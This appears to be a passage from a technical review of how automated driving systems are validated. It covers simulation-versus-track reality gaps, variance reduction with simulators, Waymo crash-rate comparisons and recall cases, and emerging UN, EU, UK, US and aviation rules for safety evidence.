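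Fremont and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and reality for four track runs with accurate position records. They simulated each run five times, using the pedestrian's actual timing. The average distances between the car's real and simulated trajectories were 5.05, 5.08, 5.85 and 10.88. The safest of the seven simulated cases exceeded the 2.5 m limit by only 3.45 m, so none had enough margin for its result to carry over to the track. Four runs are also too few to predict the next one reliably. Even if a fifth run came from the same conditions, the conformal rule gives only an 80% probability that its distance would be no larger than the largest of the four.

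A better simulator would remove only part of the difference between simulated and track results. Repeated simulations of the same run differed by 1.1 to 3.7 on average. The simulator is deterministic, so this variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. The track equipment added more variation, because somebody had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

The Skorokhod distance is also stricter than necessary here, because it measures the worst mismatch in the run. F1's collision run had the largest distance of the four, yet F1 was unsafe both in simulation and on the track. When Fremont and colleagues averaged the mismatch over a whole run, it was only 0.9 to 1.4.

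Engineers could limit the comparison to the quantity in the specification, the smallest distance to the pedestrian. For most of the cases that were safe in simulation, this distance was larger on the track than in the simulation. M3 had the largest shortfall, 3.91 m. This is still more than the best margin of 3.45 m, but the two are close enough that automatic triggering might make a guarantee possible. An even simpler option is to choose test cases with much larger margins, although a guarantee for those would not cover the difficult ones.

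### More recent comparisons

Later experiments have also found that simulation misses real failures. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* reports a 2026 experiment in which researchers applied the same perturbations to a simulated and a physical robot. Simulation caught 67% of the physical failures. Another 28 perturbations looked harmless in simulation but drove the real robot out of bounds. The paper lists friction, lighting, sensor noise and camera behaviour as possible causes.

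To find the cause of such a disagreement, engineers can replace the simulated parts with real ones in stages. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compares four set-ups for a small-scale car: pure software simulation, a physical car in a virtual environment, mixed reality, and fully real tests. A failure that first appears when the physical car replaces the simulated one probably comes from the car's dynamics or timing, while one that first appears with real camera images more likely comes from perception.

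A comparison can also expose faults in the simulator. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes tests of a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face the other way. A failed J-turn can end in a rollover, so the researchers first used simulation to find where the real test would be least risky. They then compared measurements from the real test with simulations of the same rotation. The simulator's errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were inconsistent, because a real vehicle rolls more when it accelerates harder sideways. According to the paper, neither the simulated nor the real data alone revealed this defect.

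How accurate a simulator has to be depends on what it is used to test. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that practitioners said a simulator good enough for testing planning or control may still be unsuitable for testing perception. They said shadows, reflections and materials were particularly hard or expensive to reproduce. Using several simulators doesn't fully solve the problem. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that simulators can agree with each other without matching reality, and two simulators can easily share the same mistake.

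### Using simulation to get more from each real test

A simulator can be wrong on average and still make real tests more informative. Suppose the real braking car makes 100 stops with an average of 5.0 m to spare. Simulations of the same 100 stops give an average of 4.0 m, while 100,000 other simulated stops, drawn from the same conditions, average 3.5 m. The 100 real stops were therefore easier than usual. If a difference of 1 m in simulation typically goes with 0.8 m in reality, the corrected estimate is

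5.0 − 0.8 × (4.0 − 3.5) = 4.6 m.

The simulator's predictions for the 100 stops were a metre too pessimistic, but this doesn't affect the estimate because it uses only the difference between two simulated averages. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues' test of a simulator requires the simulator's failure rate to be close to the real one.

This method is called *control variates*, and Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply it to robots and self-driving cars. Let F be the real result and ρ its correlation with the simulated result. With n paired runs, k additional simulations and the best choice of correction factor (the 0.8 above), the variance of the estimate is

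(1/n) × (1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)) × Var(F).

Without simulation, the variance would be Var(F)/n. If ρ is 0.8 and simulation is unlimited, the variance falls to 1 − 0.64 = 36% of that, so 100 real runs give an estimate as precise as about 278 would without simulation. With only 400 additional simulations, the 100 runs are equivalent to about 205. If ρ is 0.3, they are equivalent to only about 110, even with unlimited simulation.

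On real driving data, Luo and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between simulated and real results. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, 138 paired scenes and 781 additional simulations gave an estimate as precise as 807 real scenes alone would have. Across two measures and two types of road, the variance fell by 70 to 83%. However, the simulator reconstructed recorded scenes and ran the same driving policy that had produced them. A new policy may leave the recorded path, and the correlation could then be much lower.

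The results for a four-legged robot were much weaker. Luo and colleagues compared how accurately it followed speed commands in 200 real tests and in simulation. The correlation was only 0.07, so simulation barely reduced the variance. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They say that matching the improved precision without simulation would take 38% more real tests. But that figure comes from comparing 200 tests with 145, which leaves out the 50 pairs used for training. With those included, the method needs 195 real tests, only five fewer than testing without simulation.

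Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers averages, whereas safety often depends on rare, extreme outcomes. Their analysis also requires tests drawn from the conditions of interest, as does the rule for clean trials.

For pass/fail results, the benefit depends heavily on how often the simulator misses a failure. Suppose, using Fremont and colleagues' rates, that 2% of cases fail in simulation, and that five-eighths of those and one in 15 of the others fail on the track. The correlation is then 0.29, and unlimited simulation reduces the variance by only 9%. If one in 200 of the others failed on the track instead, the correlation would be 0.66 and the reduction 44%.

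### An ISO specification for simulators

On 5 November 2026, Highways News reported in *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had published ISO/PAS 34506:2026. Its full title is *Road vehicles — test scenarios for automated driving systems — Qualification of virtual test environments*. ISO uses a PAS, or publicly available specification, for urgent needs, and it requires less agreement than a full international standard.

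The specification qualifies a simulator on its performance, how it was developed, and how developers use it. Highways News doesn't list the documents a developer must provide or mention any numerical limit on how far simulated results may differ from real ones. It says the specification can support evidence for approval under a new United Nations regulation but doesn't replace the regulation's requirements.

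The performance level follows earlier research that used track tests. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led work on the specification. Four years earlier, in *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*, Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues (2022) had developed a method for measuring how well simulated results represent real ones. They checked the method with track tests at Transport Canada's test centre and used the findings to design a qualification procedure.

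The acceptable error in a simulator depends on the claim it supports, so a single numerical threshold for every simulator would make little sense. An error of 1 m is acceptable if the braking car has 3 m to spare, but not if it has 0.5 m. It would be more useful to require developers to state the largest error at which their claim still holds, then show that the error stays below it in real tests that the simulator's builders haven't used for tuning. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly want the evidence to fit the claim, and they call for public sets of paired tests that report all four combinations of simulated and real verdicts.

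*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) examines five existing approaches to judging simulators and finds that they rely mostly on what developers report about their own models, with few ways to verify it independently. The paper describes this as a significant weakness when a manufacturer buys models from outside suppliers. It also points out that all five approaches assess individual models, while a driving simulator combines many. An accurate tyre model and an accurate camera model can still produce a wrong test result when combined if, for instance, the images reach the driving software a tenth of a second too early.

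## What deployed vehicles and approval rules show about offline evidence

Once a system is in public use, people can compare its record with what its developers believed beforehand. Waymo's driverless taxis have the largest such record with published comparisons. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, close to the 275 million miles without a death that the rule for failure-free trials requires.

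### Crash rates of a driverless fleet

Waymo publishes its crash counts and compares them with human crash rates in the same areas. The human rates come from police reports and state estimates of miles driven. They cover passenger vehicles on surface streets, and Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The last two columns below are derived from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

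| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 | 1,024 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 437 |
| A serious injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 58 |

Three serious crashes is a small count, but 58 were expected, so the difference is clear. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

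The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to the first 56.7 million miles. It found that Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did (95% interval, 87 to 99%), and did not do significantly worse in any crash type. Over almost five times that mileage, the reduction at intersections is still 96%, but the reduction in rear-end crashes is only 48%.

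This pattern fits Waymo's simulations of old fatal crashes, in which its software improved the outcome in every case except those where another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo car from behind. The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the simulated percentages are accurate, because the fleet's crashes aren't a sample of the situations that were simulated.

The percentages depend heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in all five areas, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rate varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, a national estimate that may be wrong for these cities. Without this correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes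 would be 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows have no such correction, so their reductions are probably underestimates.

Some differences in driving conditions remain. The mileage data don't show when people drive, so Waymo can't adjust for the higher crash rates late at night. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when it stops abruptly and makes two other cars collide, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either.

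### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo's table counts three crashes that caused death or serious injury without separating the two, so at most three were fatal. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which implies three or four over Waymo's mileage. Zero fatal crashes would be borderline evidence of a lower death rate, but three would be no evidence of an improvement.

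Even this comparison is rough. The national rate includes country roads and freeways, and Waymo advises against using it. Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report, and a few unknown cases could matter when the count is three. The mileage also comes from many software versions, not just the one now on the road.

### Who produced the evidence

Waymo researchers led the main comparisons, and the company supplies the mileage data. It also publishes the identification number of every crash report it counts, so outsiders can check the crashes more easily than the miles. Anonymous reviewers examined the method before publication, but peer review doesn't include auditing a company's mileage records.

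Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving new cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it isn't independent. Liability claims also depend on who was to blame, so they can't replace a count of all crashes.

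*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that files crash reports, which doesn't require mileage data. Its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as Waymo's. But a fleet could have an excellent mix of crash types and still crash too often.

### How a good average can hide a fault

The average crash rate weights each situation by how often it occurs. If a software fault made an injury crash 50 times as likely in a situation that takes up one mile in 100,000, the overall rate would rise by about 0.05%, which no fleet could detect. If a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus and killed a child, that would be the fourth serious crash, and the reduction in the table would fall from 95% to 93%.

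Human drivers also make dangerous mistakes in rare situations, but different drivers make different mistakes. Every car in a fleet runs nearly the same software, so a situation that one car mishandles will probably be mishandled by the next. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

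Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a safety defect report filed with the American regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a pickup being towed this way as exceptionally rare. That may well be right. But once such a tow truck is on the road, every driverless car nearby may meet it, so the encounters aren't independent. An estimate of failure probability that assumes they are can get the average right and still badly underestimate the chance of several crashes on the same day.

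### Three failures and what the filings leave open

Offline checks can miss a failure because nobody wrote down the rule it breaks, because the environment model lacks the situation, or because developers know about the situation and consider it too rare to matter. Recall filings only partly help distinguish these explanations, because the company left the field for the cause of the defect blank or marked it "not reported" in the filings on the towed pickup and the three cases below.

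**The utility pole.** On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo recalled the software and maps of all 672 driverless cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), it lists four conditions that had to coincide:

- The pole stood inside the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
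- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of the harm in hitting it.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The map left out a road edge in the real alley, and the score was too low for a solid object. The problem was surely not a missing rule against hitting poles. If Waymo's simulations took their road edges from the same map, they would have had the same omission, and varying the traffic would not have exposed it. It is unclear from the filing whether they did, or why the score was low. Waymo fixed the problem by changing the software and adding the missing edges to the map.

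Waymo's cars are supposed to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and also to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, Waymo explains that these aims came into conflict, so a stopped car could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive off while children might still be crossing.

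The feature that made cars move out of the way had existed for some time without causing this problem. The problem began after a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, cars sometimes decided that they were blocking a school bus. A test of the prediction software alone might have shown an improvement, because the failure appeared only when the older feature used the new predictions.

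The best explanation is therefore an incomplete specification, in which both rules existed but the software gave priority to the wrong one. Waymo's remedy supports this reading, because it stops the car from putting not blocking traffic ahead of staying stopped for a bus. The filing doesn't show whether Waymo had simulated stopped school buses with the new release. If it had, the scenarios may not have included one in which the software classified the car as blocking traffic.

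In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian, according to Just Auto's *Cruise recalls all cars off the road*. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars.

The recall concerns what the car did after the impact. In a summary of its investigation, NHTSA quotes Cruise as saying that the collision-detection software could make the car pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". Leaving the traffic lane is sensible after a scrape but dangerous with a person under the car. Either the rule for pulling over had no exception for this situation, or it had one and the car failed to recognise what had happened. Cruise's description fits both explanations,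 and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) does not state the cause.

Many offline methods would miss this failure because of how they are designed. A search for counterexamples normally ends a run at the first collision, since the specification is already violated. To test what happens next, developers need a separate specification for behaviour after an impact, simulations that continue past it, and a model of a person under a vehicle, which ordinary traffic logs don't supply.

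None of these three failures is clearly a known event that someone dismissed as too rare. The closest example is a recall of 1,212 Waymo vehicles over collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. Waymo had identified the weakness before NHTSA asked about it, and kept the cars in service while it worked on updates. It seems to have considered the risk tolerable until the updates were ready, though the filing doesn't give Waymo's estimate of that risk.

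### Repairs that did not end the problem

A repair tests offline evidence better than a first release does, because the developers know which failure to look for. Waymo writes that it installed the school-bus repair in November 2025 "following successful validation". A year later NHTSA opened a query into nearly 3,000 vehicles to find out whether the repair had failed. The Straits Times reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that most of the violations NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo said the repair was in place.

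Waymo's filing doesn't describe the validation, so outsiders can't tell whether it was too small or used unrealistic buses. Simulation can easily supply the 2,995 violation-free encounters that would support a rate below one violation per 1,000 stopped buses, but those encounters may not represent real ones. The later violations may also have had a different cause from the one Waymo fixed.

Freeway construction zones caused a longer series of repairs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and later press reports give this sequence for 2026:

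| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it tracks closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area; Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software in all affected cars and returns to freeways |
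| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more cars enter closed freeway lanes; Waymo tightens its operating limits |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter a construction zone |
| Mid-November | California bars Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stops driverless freeway service elsewhere in the US |

The October and November counts come from the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which also reports that these 11 entries caused no collisions or injuries. The table shows that none of the repairs eliminated the problem, but it can't show whether each one reduced it without the number of freeway miles or construction zones.

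Waymo says that in the spring events some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, a perception error, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, an error in the decision rule. The filing doesn't give the number of events with each cause. The published crash comparison isn't evidence of safety in these situations, because its human benchmark excludes freeways and none of the 11 autumn entries involved a crash.

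In November 2026 Waymo also recalled its cars over how they respond to police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the fleet at 4,488 vehicles for both this recall and the new freeway recall. In the one known collision, a car correctly stopped for an officer, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from view. When the way ahead cleared, the car drove off without permission and hit another vehicle.

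The difference between the correct rule and the car's behavior is easy to write in temporal logic. The car should stay stopped *until* the officer releases it, but it behaved as if it had to stay stopped only *while* it could see the signal. A test in which the officer remains visible can't distinguish these two rules.

Sometimes developers respond to a failure by shrinking the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system may drive. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads, its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. While it worked on a permanent repair, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA (2026). This is a good temporary measure because it only requires knowing where the floods are, without proof that the software can handle them.

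### The UN rules and the safety case

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require a *safety case* rather than setting one performance threshold. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, based on evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. The manufacturer must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), and monitor the vehicles after they go on sale.

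The evidence has to show "no unreasonable risk", and the tests have to meet credibility criteria. The new ISO specification for simulators could help tests meet those criteria. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) adds that manufacturers must have their safety management audited and that the cars must record safety data. An official of the working party responsible for the rules told AFP that he expected them to enter into force in January 2027.

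The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Once a country in the 1958 agreement approves a vehicle, it can be sold in the other member countries without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition of approvals.

A safety case suits the evidence in this field better than a single number. It can combine a proof about braking, a measured lower limit on brake performance and a failure-rate estimate for pedestrians, along with the assumptions behind each. Its disadvantage is that "unreasonable" risk has no agreed threshold. Two authorities could disagree about the same safety case, and under the 1958 agreement, approval by the more lenient one could open the market in the other's country. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but called them the start of an evolving framework,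 not a definitive validation of the technology.

### Europe's approval before and after sale

European Union Regulation 2022/1426 has set rules for approving automated driving systems since 2022. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that these rules never resolve the uncertainty about how a car with such a system will behave. Regulators limit the conditions in which the car may drive and test its behaviour in chosen scenarios, but they don't inspect how each component produces that behaviour. They then rely on road tests and on surveillance after the car goes on sale. Eriksson concludes that testing and use are no longer separate, and that the public have become subjects in a continuing experiment.

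The recalls support his description. On 22 September 2025, Waymo learned about the school-bus failure by monitoring its cars in traffic, and it finished installing the first repair eight weeks later. But no regulator could have removed all the uncertainty beforehand, because measuring rare failures takes too many miles. It is more useful to ask how much harm a fault can do before someone notices it. A small fleet with tight operating limits and automatic reporting reduces that harm. Better monitoring still doesn't answer the objection that other road users haven't agreed to take part.

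### Britain's careful and competent driver

The National Law Review (2026) reports that Britain's draft safety principles, which the government opened for consultation on 17 June 2026, require an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Any comparison data must come from similar places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the rules.

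Waymo's published comparison doesn't meet the British standard, because its benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Its cars might still be safer than those drivers. On the published figures, they would do worse only if careful drivers had an injury-crash rate below 18% of the average. Some drivers may be that safe, so the British test is much harder to pass than a comparison with all drivers.

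The draft also contains principles that can't be checked using a crash rate. Cars should obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. A car that drives through a closed lane breaks the first principle even if it doesn't hit anything. Developers can test cars against such rules offline, provided someone makes the rules precise enough for a simulator.

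### American plans for behavioural tests

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving yet. NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. He said in an interview for Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that he hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends.

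On 30 and 31 July 2026, NHTSA announced that it will fund a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the future standards, and that it is updating its technical guidance for the first time since 2017, according to the law firm Hunton (2026). The guidance topics include emergency responders and behaviour after a crash. The Cruise crash shows why behaviour after a crash needs its own specification.

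NHTSA also gave Zoox, another robotaxi company, the first commercial exemption of its kind. Zoox may deploy cars that don't meet parts of eight federal standards, including those for mirrors, windscreen wipers and brakes. These standards mostly cover equipment, so the exemption isn't a finding that the software drives safely. NHTSA kept the power to set operating conditions and change them as the technology develops.

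Fixed tests would be easier to enforce than a safety case and would be the same for every company. But the certainty Morrison wants would cover only whether a vehicle passes the tests. The August 2025 release could have passed a school-bus test with one standard approach if the car never concluded that it was blocking the bus. Regulators could reduce this problem by varying the scenarios and keeping some secret, as long as the pass criteria stay public.

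### Proofs and machine learning in aviation

Aviation gives formal proof a more definite role. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, lists verification objectives that developers must meet, with more of them for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Its 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets developers meet some of these objectives with formal methods instead of reviews or tests. They must justify that the method is sound and state its assumptions. If the proof is about source code, they also need evidence that the property still holds for the program the computer runs. This addresses the kind of gap found in the nuclear inspection robot, which ran Python although the proof covered a Dafny version.

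A proof doesn't remove the need for tests on the aircraft's own hardware, and it can't show that the requirements are right. In the school-bus case, software that implemented the wrong priorities would have passed a proof that it met its requirements. Aircraft developers therefore analyse hazards and validate requirements separately.

DO-178C is poorly suited to neural networks. It expects developers to trace every piece of code to a requirement and to show that their tests exercise the code's structure. But a neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. A few inputs are also enough to run nearly every line of the network's code, so covering the code shows little about how the network behaves.

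Aviation rules for machine learning were unfinished in late 2025. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency had published guidance for systems that assist or cooperate with people, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on more formal specifications. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were drafting a joint development standard, ARP6983/ED-324. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguished networks that stay fixed after training from systems that keep learning in use, and proposed starting with lower-risk applications.

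Proofs could help most with fixed networks that take a few physical quantities as input, as the collision-avoidance networks do. A network that finds runways in camera images should report a runway whenever one is visible, but nobody can write "a runway is visible" as a condition on pixel values.
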